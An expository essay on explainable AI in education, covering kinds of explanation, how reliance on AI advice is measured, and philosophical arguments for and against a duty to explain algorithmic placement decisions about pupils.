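# Explaining AI recommendations so that people can decide how far to agree with them

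## What an explained recommendation is, and how agreement with it is measured

An AI recommendation is a judgement or action that an AI system proposes to a person, who may accept, change or reject it. Doctors receive such recommendations about diagnoses, bank staff about loans, and teachers about marks, exercises and pupils at risk of failing. An explanation is information given with the recommendation about why the system made it. Research on developing such explanations is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Interest in XAI comes partly from the ethical principle of explicability, which holds that an AI system's workings should be intelligible and that someone should be accountable for them. It also comes from the hope that people can better judge how far to agree with a recommendation when they know the reasons for it.

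A school might use a system to sort pupils into mathematics groups. The system processes a pupil's test marks, homework record and attendance, predicts whether he will reach the expected standard by the end of the year, and recommends that he join the remedial group. His teacher is the decision-maker, and she can still put him in the ordinary group. The pupil is the affected person, who lives with the result and may never see the recommendation. One person can hold both roles, as when a learner chooses his next exercise from a tutoring program's suggestions.

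Colleges in the United States already do something close to this. According to *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, at least 71% of them use a test to sort students into courses. The researchers instead built an algorithm that predicts readiness for college work. The project's page, *Evaluation of Alternative Placement Systems and Student Outcomes*, lists placement test scores, high school grades and time out of school among the possible inputs. A wrongly placed student gets an unsuitable curriculum and may pay tuition for remedial courses that earn no credit towards a degree.

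### Five explanations of one recommendation

Suppose the system estimates the pupil's risk of missing the standard at 72%, compared with an average of 30% for his year. The teacher could receive any of the following with the recommendation (the figures are invented).

| Type of explanation | What the teacher reads |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Low mark in the fractions test: +25 points of risk. Missed homework: +20. Good attendance: −3. |
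| Counterfactual | With 58 instead of 47 in the fractions test, the recommendation would have been the ordinary group. |
| Similar past pupils | Three earlier pupils had records like this one. Two of them stayed in the ordinary group and missed the standard. |
| Written rationale | He has not mastered fractions, which the coming units depend on, and he is behind with homework. A smaller group would give him time to catch up. |
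| Bare confidence figure | Remedial group: 72%. |

A feature attribution shows how much each input raised or lowered the output. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) applied two common methods, LIME and SHAP, to predictions of student success. LIME fits a simple model, such as a linear regression, that approximates the complicated one. SHAP, which is based on game theory, adds the inputs one at a time and averages how much the prediction changes when each is added, over every possible order. The SHAP attributions add up to the difference between this pupil's prediction and the average prediction, here 25 + 20 − 3 = 42 points.

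This shows the teacher that two pupils with the same prediction may need different help. *A Multi-level Analysis of Factors Associated with Student Performance* (2025), which used SHAP on Brazilian school data, describes how one group might have low predictions because of school factors, such as a less experienced teacher, and another because of family circumstances. But the figures explain how the model reached its prediction, not why the pupil is struggling. Missed homework may add 20 points because it often goes with trouble at home, which the system has no data on. Making the pupil hand in his homework would not solve that trouble.

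A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have changed the output. In education, *KTCF* (2026) applies the idea to knowledge tracing, in which a model estimates from a student's past answers which skills the student has mastered. The explanation is a set of earlier mistakes that, if corrected, would have led the model to predict mastery. The teacher in the example learns that the pupil fell 11 marks short, which is useful because one bad morning could account for the gap. She does not learn whether better homework would also have changed the recommendation, or whether 11 more marks would mean that he understood fractions or only that he had practised the test.

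A teacher can easily discuss similar past pupils with colleagues, and may even remember them. But she cannot see how similarity was measured. A boy who arrived from another country last month may match the earlier pupils only on marks. The examples also don't show how those pupils would have done in the other group.

A written rationale is the easiest of the five to read and probably the hardest to check. A language model usually writes it, and it may not describe what actually produced the output. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does. For example, the remark in the table about the coming units makes sense as a teaching reason, but the system was never given the syllabus. Readers often miss such problems, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

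The confidence figure contains no reasons. *Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two versions of a mechanic's diagnostic tool. One reports that an earlier car with the same symptoms had a faulty joint, while the other, a neural network, gives an 85% probability that the joint is at fault. A probability helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that of 100 pupils given a 72% probability of missing the standard, about 72 do miss it.

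People give more weight to confident advice even when the confidence doesn't indicate accuracy. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), volunteers judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. In the first of two experiments, higher average confidence raised an adviser's influence almost as much as an equal increase in accuracy did (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.29), although the more confident advisers were not right more often.

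### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An explanation's value as evidence depends on how the developers produced it. Some models are readable by design. A school could use the rule "remedial group if the fractions mark is under 50 and a quarter of the homework is missing", and anyone who knew it could see exactly why the pupil got his recommendation. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that no teacher can interpret, so developers run a second procedure on the finished model to explain it. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) calls explanations from readable models intrinsic and those added afterwards post-hoc. LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods.

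Some systems reason from stored cases, so the similar past pupils they show are the basis of the recommendation. A developer can also search for similar pupils after a neural network has made its prediction, but those pupils only illustrate the prediction.

The difference matters because a post-hoc explanation can be wrong while the recommendation is right, and vice versa. Some schools may prefer a model that performs less well but that staff can understand. Bellas and colleagues note that explainability takes priority in education and healthcare, even when it lowers performance somewhat.

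All five entries in the table are local explanations, because each concerns one output for one pupil. A global explanation covers the model as a whole. It might show that, across the year group, the fractions mark counts for more than any other input. A head teacher deciding whether to buy the system needs a global explanation, which could reveal that home address strongly affects every prediction. It would not show what mattered most for a single pupil, which may have been homework.

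### Reliance, its errors, and trust

Reliance means acting on a recommendation. Over-reliance is following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Measuring either requires knowing which recommendations were right. Experimenters can choose tasks with known answers, but a school often cannot tell whether it was right to place a pupil in the remedial group, because nobody sees how that pupil would have done in the ordinary one.

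Discernment is following right recommendations more often than wrong ones. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. One teacher accepts all 100, so she follows right and wrong recommendations at the same rate and shows no discernment. Her colleague accepts 72 of the 80 right recommendations (90%) and 8 of the 20 wrong ones (40%), a difference of 50 percentage points. A simple count of agreement would rank the first teacher higher, at 100% to his 80%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates reliance, the probability that a person follows the recommendation, from the person's difficulty in telling one case from another. Final accuracy depends on both, and on how often the system is right.

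An explanation can change how much people rely on advice without changing how well they tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, however, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on whether participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When most advice is right, following more of it will raise such a score even if nobody has become better at spotting errors.

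Researchers also need to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which asked people to decide both before and after seeing it. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns, and researchers disagree about how to classify them. For example, the teacher may have already chosen the remedial group when the system recommends it too, and both may be wrong. The older approach counts this as over-reliance. A newer one excludes the case because the teacher might have made the same mistake without the advice.

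The newer approach measures how often people who start out wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who start out right reject wrong advice. These two rates can move in opposite directions, so reporting only the first can make an explanation look better than it is. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw feature-based explanations, but they rejected wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

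*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, whereas reliance is whether people act on that party's advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but the answers only weakly predict behaviour. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust scores correlated only moderately with following the AI's advice (r = 0.425) and accounted for about 18% of the variation in it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted the competence of AI systems, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on them anyway. They had high trust in human experts but relied on them little.

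For such reasons, some researchers measure behaviour instead of using questionnaires. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites complaints that trust scales are unreliable, open to bias and easy to misread, and measures what participants did. Counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values rather than a single value increased reliance, but only when participants could see all the information about the case. This increase in reliance is not evidence of better judgement.

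### Weight of advice

A placement is a yes-or-no matter. With a mark, the teacher can go part of the way towards the advice, and researchers then use the weight of advice: the share of the distance from her first estimate to the advice that she moves after seeing it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

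Say a teacher first gives an essay 60, the AI proposes 75, and she settles on 70. She has moved 10 of a possible 15 marks, so the weight is 10/15, or 0.67. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 60 and 1 if she had moved to 75. The weight can also fall outside this range. If she had dropped to 55, away from the advice, it would be −0.33. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had proposed 61 and she had moved to 63, the weight would be 3, but this would not mean that she trusted the AI three times as much as if she had settled on 61. Zonca and colleagues left out trials in which the two starting answers were nearly the same.

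The best weight is generally between 0 and 1, because the teacher and the system usually each have some information that the other lacks. Two independent estimates also tend to err in different ways, so averaging them cancels part of the error. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, set out a model for calculating the best weight. The weight on the advice is r / (1 + r), where r is the variance of the person's own error divided by the variance of the adviser's error. If the teacher and the AI are equally precise, r is 1 and the weight is 0.5, which would put the essay at 67.5. The teacher's 70 would be the correct compromise if the AI's error variance were half of hers, since r would then be 2 and the weight two thirds. The weight would be 1 only if the adviser never erred, and 0 only if its output carried no information. All this assumes that the two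 errors are independent. A system trained on the same teacher's past marks would share her blind spots, so its agreement with her would be weak evidence that the mark was right.

Most people move less towards advice than they should. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those whose descriptions suggested high quality. In the first experiment by Zonca and colleagues, participants moved 36% of the way on average, although the advisers were on the whole as accurate as they were and 50% would have been best. One account is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. If that is correct, an explanation might help by giving the adviser's reasons, though it could just as well draw people towards bad advice.

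An average weight can mislead too. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it entirely the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. The weight also doesn't show whether the move was an improvement. The teacher's move from 60 to 70, a weight of 0.67, brought her closer to the correct mark if the essay deserved 72, but took her further away if it deserved 62. To test discernment, researchers have to compare the weight people give to good advice with the weight they give to bad advice. This requires a correct mark, which two experienced examiners may not agree on.

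## Arguments for and against a duty to explain

Whether a school owes its teachers or pupils an explanation of a placement system is an ethical question, so the school cannot answer it just by measuring how far teachers agree with the system. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question under the heading of explicability.

### The principle of explicability

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared six existing statements of AI ethics to find out what they had in common. The documents included the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and a report by a House of Lords committee, and together contained 47 principles. Much of this material fitted under the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (people's right to make their own decisions) and justice. But all six documents also called for people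 to be able to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for them. The documents used different words for this, such as transparency, accountability and intelligibility. Floridi and colleagues made it a fifth principle, called explicability.

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) divide the principle into intelligibility ("How does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). A school can have one without the other. The head teacher may take full responsibility for a placement system although nobody can explain how it calculated a risk of 72%. Or the school may publish a simple rule that every parent understands, but have nobody who will hear complaints about it.

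In both papers, explicability serves the other four principles. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand its effects. They cannot make an informed choice about handing a decision to an AI system unless they know how it would act in their place. After a bad outcome, they cannot get justice without knowing who was responsible and why it happened. Floridi and colleagues therefore recommended that people be able to get a factual, direct and clear explanation of socially significant decisions, especially when something has gone wrong.

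Agreement among six documents shows that many people want explicability, but it doesn't establish a duty to provide it. Floridi and Cowls also acknowledge that the documents all came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies. And if explicability matters only because it serves other principles, it may not be a separate principle. A doctor already has to explain a treatment because patients cannot consent to something they don't understand, so the principle of autonomy may be enough to require explanations. More importantly, if an explanation is valuable only as a means, nobody has a duty to give one that doesn't serve its purpose.

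### A duty that other duties can outweigh

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, points out that Floridi and his co-authors never made clear how binding the principle of explicability is. Cheon treats it as a prima facie duty, as medical ethicists usually treat the other four principles, meaning that it holds unless there is a good reason to override it. Cheon applies the duty where a system's use is morally significant, and concentrates on systems that assess a person's abilities or character in ways that affect their life. The duty therefore covers a system that sorts pupils into mathematics groups, but not a program that plays Go.

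Other concerns can outweigh the duty to explain. A hospital may be justified in using an unreadable diagnostic system if it is more accurate, because errors can kill patients. An emergency service may have no time for explanations. A full explanation of a hiring decision could reveal private information about an applicant, and a simple, readable model may rely on a variable that stands in for race or gender. Cheon adds that such trade-offs are legitimate only if the people affected accept them. This condition is demanding, since a school that preferred a more accurate but unreadable system would have to ask pupils and parents to accept that choice.

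Developers hold the duty first, since only they can make a system explicable. Organisations that buy systems have to insist that developers do so, and regulators have to make sure that they do. Cheon thinks that decision-makers should receive explanations for the sake of their autonomy, and that affected people should receive them so that their trust is warranted. Cheon discusses responsibility as part of autonomy, but it supports a separate argument.

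### The argument from autonomy

1. A decision-maker is autonomous only if she can accept, change or reject a recommendation on her own judgement.
2. To judge it, she has to weigh the reasons for it against whatever else she knows.
3. She cannot weigh reasons that she cannot see, so without them she will tend to defer to the system.
4. An explanation lets her see the reasons and weigh them.

Those who build and buy the system should therefore give her an explanation. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) criticises the principle but agrees that its main purpose is to let people accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's output. He calls this meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons.

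The second premise is open to doubt. Floridi and Cowls themselves describe autonomy as the power to choose which decisions to make and which to hand over, provided that people can take back the ones they hand over. Deferring to a system is compatible with this kind of autonomy if the person has a good reason to defer. If the teacher knows that the placement system is right about 80 pupils in 100 and that most of its mistakes concern recent arrivals, she can follow it for a pupil who has been at the school for years and ignore it for one who came last month, without an explanation of either recommendation.

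But she would then miss mistakes that don't fit the pattern. For example, a long-standing pupil may have failed one test in the week his father died. If the explanation shows that this test accounts for most of the predicted risk, the teacher can allow for the death, which the system has no information about. The case for explaining individual recommendations is strongest when the decision-maker has relevant information that the system lacks. It also assumes that she will read the explanation and connect it to what she knows.

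### The argument from warranted trust

1. People should be able to accept a decision about themselves on good grounds, and not merely because someone in authority made it.
2. Good grounds include evidence that the decision rested on fair and relevant considerations, as well as evidence that the system is usually right.
3. When a system is opaque, nobody can tell which considerations produced its output.
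4. An explanation shows what they were.

Decision-makers owe affected people an explanation. Its aim is not to increase people's trust in the system, which a company might want whether or not its product deserved it. Cheon asks when trust would be justified, and borrows an answer from the philosopher Karen Jones. A trustworthy person is competent, and treats the fact that someone is counting on her to do something as a compelling reason to do it. Software can be competent but cannot respond to anyone's interests, so a pupil who trusts a placement system is really trusting the people and institutions around it, including the developers, the school and whoever tested the product.

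Accuracy alone may not be enough. Two systems that place children in groups could be equally accurate, with one relying on fractions marks and the other on home address. A parent could reasonably accept a decision based on marks and object to one based on address, even if both put the child in the same group.

Robbins doubts that explanations help affected people much. A rejected loan applicant may learn that her debts were too high for her income, but she cannot tell whether they were high enough to justify the rejection. Only someone who knows lending could judge that, so Robbins would direct the explanation to the person using the algorithm. Robbins still accepts that affected people should sometimes get explanations for other ethical reasons, such as letting them contest a mistake or find out what to change. Cheon replies that an explanation can be necessary for warranted trust without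 being sufficient, and that it has purposes other than control over the decision.

The premises show that somebody should be able to check the considerations, but they don't quite establish that each affected person must receive an explanation. Most patients trust a medicine because a regulator has examined the evidence, which they have never read. An inspector could examine a placement system on pupils' behalf in the same way. A pupil has a stronger claim to an explanation when he knows something the inspector doesn't, for example that the school recorded his homework wrongly.

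### The argument from responsibility

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three senses of responsibility: being the author of an action and liable for it, having a duty of care for some task, and having to justify one's conduct with good reasons. The third sense gives the most direct argument for explanation. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues develop a version of it in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022), which runs roughly as follows:

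1. Someone should be responsible for a decision based on an AI system's output.
2. This often requires a person who makes the particular decision and is directly responsible for it.
3. A person can be responsible for a decision only if she knows enough about what she is doing.
4. To know enough, she needs an explanation of the system's recommendation.

The argument is most convincing when the person and the system disagree, which is the case Schmidt and colleagues use to support it. If a teacher has already decided to put a child in the remedial group, she can give the parents her own reasons, whatever the system recommends. If she had chosen the ordinary group and changed her mind after seeing the system's recommendation, she needs to say why. Without an explanation from the system, she can say only that the computer recommended it.

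She might answer that the system is right more often than she is. That can be a good reason for a policy of following the system, but it doesn't support a judgement about this boy. Robbins illustrates the difference with the best heart surgeon in the world, who leaves a sponge inside a patient. If a nurse asked why, nobody would be satisfied to hear that it must have been right because the best surgeon did it.

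Even a true explanation may not give the teacher what she needs. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, distinguish explanation, which describes how someone or something reached a judgement, from justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. "Missed homework: +20 points" is an explanation, but the teacher still has to decide for herself whether missed homework is a good reason to put a boy in the remedial group.

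### Whether the duty belongs to AI or to decisions

Robbins's main objection is that some decisions need reasons and others don't, whoever makes them. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and cannot say why. Requiring children to be "explicable" in general would be absurd, and he thinks requiring it of AI is equally mistaken. One of his examples is Cortis, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected them about 30 seconds faster than human operators and was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for the operators. Robbins thinks it would be wrong to give up that benefit because the program cannot explain its decisions.

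Cheon largely accepts the point by limiting the duty to morally significant uses. Robbins anticipates this reply and answers that the principle then has nothing to do with AI, since it merely lists decisions that need reasons. But AI does make a practical difference. When a parent asks a teacher to explain a decision she has made, the teacher can usually say something relevant. If the school has bought a system that cannot produce reasons, asking afterwards is useless, so the school has to think about the need for reasons before it buys.

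It is also hard to know in advance which uses are harmless. Robbins says Cortis cannot cause harm, because an operator who gets no alert is no worse off than before. But in a footnote he mentions the concern that operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program detects one.

Robbins's other objection is a dilemma he calls a Catch-22. Suppose a bank uses machine learning to decide on loans, and a member of staff checks the explanations. She must reject an explanation that mentions the applicant's height and may accept one that mentions savings and debts. To do this, she must already know which considerations are acceptable. But if the bank knows these considerations, Robbins argues, it can write them into an ordinary program and does not need machine learning.

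The last step overlooks that people can often recognise an acceptable consideration without knowing how much it should count. A teacher knows that marks in fractions are relevant to placing a pupil in a mathematics group and that hair colour isn't, but she may have no idea whether a mark of 47 matters more than six missed homeworks. Machine learning can estimate this from data on past pupils. Robbins himself allows that an explanation might point to a consideration nobody had thought of, which researchers could then test.

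The dilemma is harder to escape when a model relies on complicated combinations of inputs, because the teacher cannot say whether those combinations are acceptable. For decisions that need reasons, Robbins would use only programs whose rules were written by people. He does not dispute that a rejected loan applicant should get reasons, but he thinks an opaque system should not be making the decision. His position is in some ways stricter than Cheon's.

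### Proven treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London makes a different objection, based on medicine. As Hatherley and colleagues recount, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Patients accept such treatments because they work. London concludes that accuracy should come first, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" if it means more missed diagnoses. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise.

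Hatherley and colleagues have two main replies. The first is that an accurate system does not necessarily make patients healthier, because a doctor has to interpret its output and act on it. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, or misread its output, so a less accurate system that they use well could do more good. The second is that readable models may not be less accurate. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models can match neural networks when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables, as medical records often do. School records often consist of such variables too.

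The first reply shows only that readable systems could lead to better outcomes. Hatherley and colleagues do not show that they generally do, and whether they do probably varies between hospitals and tasks. They also argue that designers should consider doctors' preference for readable systems, even if it is a prejudice, because doctors may otherwise not use the systems. That is a practical reason to provide explanations, but it does not show that anyone is owed an explanation.

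Cheon's reply is more useful for schools. Cheon agrees that nobody needs to explain how a pill works if trials have proved it safe and effective and doctors know when to prescribe it. Patients want a pill to work, but people also expect decisions about them to be fair, and a good success rate does not prove fairness. The comparison with aspirin is also weak because researchers can test a drug by comparing a group that takes it with one that doesn't, while few schools have run anything like a trial of their placements. London's argument supports opaque systems only for tasks on which someone has properly tested them.

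### Human reasons are hidden too

People are often mistaken about why they made a decision and invent plausible reasons afterwards. A teacher may sincerely say she put a boy in the remedial group because of his marks, when his manner in class influenced her more. If schools accept her judgement, it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine. Peters (2024) makes a related point about science in *Living with Uncertainty*. The philosopher Koskinen holds that researchers cannot take informed responsibility for an AI tool's classifications if nobody can explain the criteria behind them. Peters objects that Koskinen overlooks how similar human and AI opacity are.

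One reply is that other people can explain a human decision even when the person who made it can't. Professionals absorb the norms of their training and workplace, and often follow them without being able to state them. An outsider can study those norms to work out why a doctor or teacher made a particular decision. A colleague of the teacher's might explain her choice by pointing out that their department usually treats fractions as the test of readiness. A neural network has no professional training of this kind, and the patterns it uses may not match any norm people would recognise.

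This is a reasonable answer to the charge of a double standard, but it has limits. The department's habits explain why its teachers tend to decide as they do, but not why this teacher made this decision about this boy. Knowing them is more like having a global explanation of a model than a local one. The habits may also be unfair, and a model trained on past placements can learn them.

A simpler reply is that hidden motives are a reason to ask more of people and don't justify lowering the standard for machines. Schools already ask more of teachers when they require written criteria or have a second teacher review a placement. Unlike the software, a teacher can also reconsider when a parent questions her, and she remains answerable for the result.

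### Explanations that nobody can check

Robbins (2025) makes the most recent and most sweeping objection in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* He considers only local, post-hoc explanations and finds no ethical value in them. He divides outputs into those people can verify and those they cannot. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right, so the doctor gains nothing ethically from an explanation. Robbins accepts that researchers might still learn something about skin cancer from the explanation.

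No test can confirm that a hiring system chose the best candidate, because even if that candidate does well, another might have done better. Robbins argues that an explanation cannot help in such cases, though they seem to need one most, because nobody can check the explanation either. He compares it to a translation from a language that only the translator knows, and to a second committee's guess about why a hiring committee chose someone, made without speaking to its members. The explanation may also fail to reveal that the model uses a combination of inputs that stands in for race.

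His treatment of verifiable outputs overlooks the fact that people often don't verify outputs that they could. Doctors order biopsies for suspicious moles, but if the system classifies a mole as harmless, they may not order one, and the classification may go unchecked. An explanation could matter in such a case.

Pupil placement is one of the unverifiable cases, so the objection is serious for schools. But people can still check the explanation to some extent. If, according to a counterfactual explanation, a fractions mark of 58 would have changed the recommendation, the school can enter 58 and see whether it does. Developers can test feature attributions similarly, by changing the inputs that supposedly mattered most, although the result is less definite. These tests show whether the explanation is faithful to the model, but they don't show whether the placement was right.

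Robbins has a stronger argument about what explanations leave out. If an explanation shows that home address raised a pupil's risk by 15 points, and the developers have checked this, the school has good reason to investigate. If address doesn't appear, the school cannot conclude that the system is fair, because several harmless-looking inputs may together carry the same information. So explanations are better at revealing some kinds of unfairness than at ruling them out. Robbins recommends avoiding opaque models where reasons are essential, and his objection does not apply to models that people can read directly.

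### Which argument depends on how people use explanations

All three arguments require faithful explanations. If an explanation misstates the model's reasons, the teacher cannot weigh them, the pupil has no grounds for trust and the parents have no real answer. Researchers can test faithfulness by examining the system, without studying the people who read its explanations.

The arguments from trust and responsibility do not depend on explanations improving decisions. If a pupil is entitled to know why he is in the remedial group, he keeps that entitlement even if the answer changes nobody's mind. A teacher who must justify her decision still has to do so even if the explanation did not improve it.

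The argument from autonomy depends on the empirical claim that people who see the reasons for a recommendation will weigh them instead of deferring. If they do, they should get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, at least when they have relevant information that the system lacks. But people might also treat the mere presence of reasons as a sign that the system is right. If explanations mostly make people agree more, whether the recommendation is right or wrong, then the argument from autonomy does not support providing them.

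## Why autonomy and explanation matter especially in education

The arguments for explaining AI recommendations apply to hospitals and banks as well as schools, but writers on education often say that schools have reasons of their own to want explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education* (Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues, 2022) gives several: learners should take responsibility for their own learning, educational data are noisy, and a flawed system can teach misconceptions or encourage students to game it. Official bodies also want explanations. Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical principles for artificial intelligence in education*, compared six documents from UNESCO, the OECD and European institutions, and found explainability in five and human autonomy in four. They conclude that algorithms should be "explainable and justifiable for specific educational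 purposes".

Such lists don't show why a school should explain something that a bank could leave unexplained. Four arguments might show this: education aims to teach pupils to judge for themselves, pupils cannot easily object or leave, teachers have to give reasons, and an explanation can itself teach.

### Judgement as an aim of education

Teachers have to respect students' autonomy, but they are also trying to develop it. In medicine and banking, autonomy limits what professionals may do to a person. Doctors may not operate without a patient's consent, but they don't have to make him better at medical decisions, and he will probably recover just as well if he follows good advice without thinking about it. A bank has even less interest in improving a borrower's judgement.

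According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education*, Socrates and his successors held that education should make students inclined to seek reasons, able to evaluate them, and willing to act on the result. If that is right, a program can harm a pupil even when all its recommendations are good, and measuring its accuracy would not reveal the harm. Suppose a program chooses a boy's mathematics exercises from the age of 11 to 16, he always does what it suggests, and his marks rise. When he has to revise for an exam without the program, he cannot tell which topics he is weak in, because he has never had to work that out.

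Nguyen and colleagues fear that automated decisions will weaken learners' self-regulation and independent thought. They distinguish autonomy of action, the ability to act on one's preferences without outside restrictions, from autonomy of will, the ability to form one's own wishes and motives. The boy had autonomy of action, since he could have rejected any exercise, but five years of accepting them did little to develop his autonomy of will. A button to override the system is therefore not enough to protect a learner.

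Philosophers disagree about whether schools should aim at autonomy. Michael Hand argues in *Against Autonomy as an Educational Aim* (2006) that autonomy is not a defensible aim in any sense of the word. Wendelborn (2020), in *Against Michael Hand's 'Against Autonomy as An Educational Aim'*, replies that part of the argument relies on an ambiguity and another part misses the point of the concept. Hand (2020) rejects both objections in *Autonomy, practical rationality and being at one with oneself*. Swaine, in *The false right to autonomy in education*, worries that autonomy, as theorists usually describe it, lets people use their imaginations in unhealthy ways that conflict with good character. By contrast, Schinkel (2010) quotes Levinson's view that the ideal of autonomy requires the state to make liberal schooling compulsory.

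The case for explaining AI recommendations doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Deciding everything for oneself would be foolish, and a person with appendicitis should listen to the surgeon. Schools need only aim for pupils to recognise when advice deserves to be followed, which is close to what researchers call discernment. Even someone who rejects autonomy as an ideal could accept this aim, because deferring sensibly requires recognising good advice. Christopher Winch similarly argues that public education in a democracy has to aim at some form of autonomy, but that a minimal form is enough.

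A more serious difficulty is that pupils may defer to the program despite its explanations. A boy can read why it chose an exercise and then do it without questioning the choice. He might get more practice in judging if the program asked him to choose an exercise before recommending one, or offered him three and asked which he needed most. In *AI, Explainable AI and Evaluative AI*, López-Pernas, Oliveira and colleagues discuss systems that give evidence for and against the user's own hypothesis instead of defending a single answer. In *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023), school students who could adjust the exercises recommended to them seemed to reflect more on what they had mastered, although the control did not significantly change their trust.

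Pupils will also meet plenty of unexplained advice as adults. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where researchers debated whether to demand explainable systems or teach people to cope with opaque ones, and favoured doing both. They noted that full explainability is hard to achieve and that users don't always understand what developers disclose. They concluded that transparency should serve a purpose, such as oversight or an informed decision. Pupils who have only judged advice by the reasons given with it would be badly prepared for unexplained advice. They also need to learn to check a system's past record, or to work out an answer themselves and compare.

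An explanation can at least invite disagreement. Khosravi and colleagues quote a notice displayed by AcaWriter, a program that comments on university students' writing. According to the notice, the program doesn't really understand writing as people do, and it is fine for students to think the program got something wrong. Students who take this seriously have to decide whether each comment is correct.

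### Pupils who cannot easily object or leave

An 11-year-old cannot change schools by himself the way a borrower can try another bank or a patient can ask another doctor. He also may not realise that anyone has made a decision about him. Nguyen and colleagues describe children and young people as a vulnerable group who deserve special care.

Mistakes about pupils can also build up over the years. Suppose the ordinary mathematics group covers 30 topics a year and the remedial group covers 20. The system recommends the remedial group for a boy who would have coped in the ordinary one. He learns everything his teacher covers, but he can score at most 67% on an end-of-year test of all 30 topics. If the school requires 70% for the ordinary group, the system will recommend the remedial group again, and this time its assessment of what he knows will be correct. An explanation that cites his low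 mark will be faithful, but nobody who looks only at the second recommendation could discover the original mistake.

The school should therefore explain the first placement when making it, while an objection can still prevent the damage. It should also keep the explanation so that next year's teacher can see what the placement was based on.

Some pupils are probably more likely than others to receive a wrong recommendation. Khosravi and colleagues cite research in which AI models classified forum posts more accurately when the student's first language was English. If a placement system had a similar weakness, it would misplace recent arrivals more often, and their parents might struggle to question the decision in a language they were still learning.

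A school can explain a pupil's placement in a group without letting him decide it. Adults rightly decide a great deal for children, and a school that let pupils veto their groups would probably serve them badly. But adults have this authority because they should act in the child's interests, and someone has to be able to check that they do. While the child is young, checking is mostly his parents' job, so they have the stronger claim to an explanation. By 17, when he is choosing courses that will affect his career, he has a strong claim himself.

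Vulnerability is an even better argument for a right to challenge decisions. Bellas and colleagues recommend that schools document their decisions and create an appeal process for learners. An explanation helps a family write an appeal, because they can dispute a particular mark or a missing piece of homework. But if the school never changes a placement, the explanation only helps them understand a decision they cannot change. Viberg and colleagues point out that rigid curricula and high-stakes tests already restrict agency in many school systems, so AI is not the only obstacle.

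### Teachers who have to give reasons

Explaining decisions is a routine part of a teacher's job. Khosravi and colleagues mention feedback to students, consultations with parents and accountability to governments. Bellas and colleagues add that teachers should be able to say why they use a particular AI tool.

A teacher needs to know the reasons for a pupil's placement because she will work with him for the next year, whereas a bank that rejects a loan applicant often has no further dealings with them. If the pupil's fractions mark put him in the remedial group, she will begin with fractions. If it was missed homework, she may first phone his parents. A colleague who takes over the group in January needs the same information, but the first teacher can't pass it on if the AI system never gave it to her.

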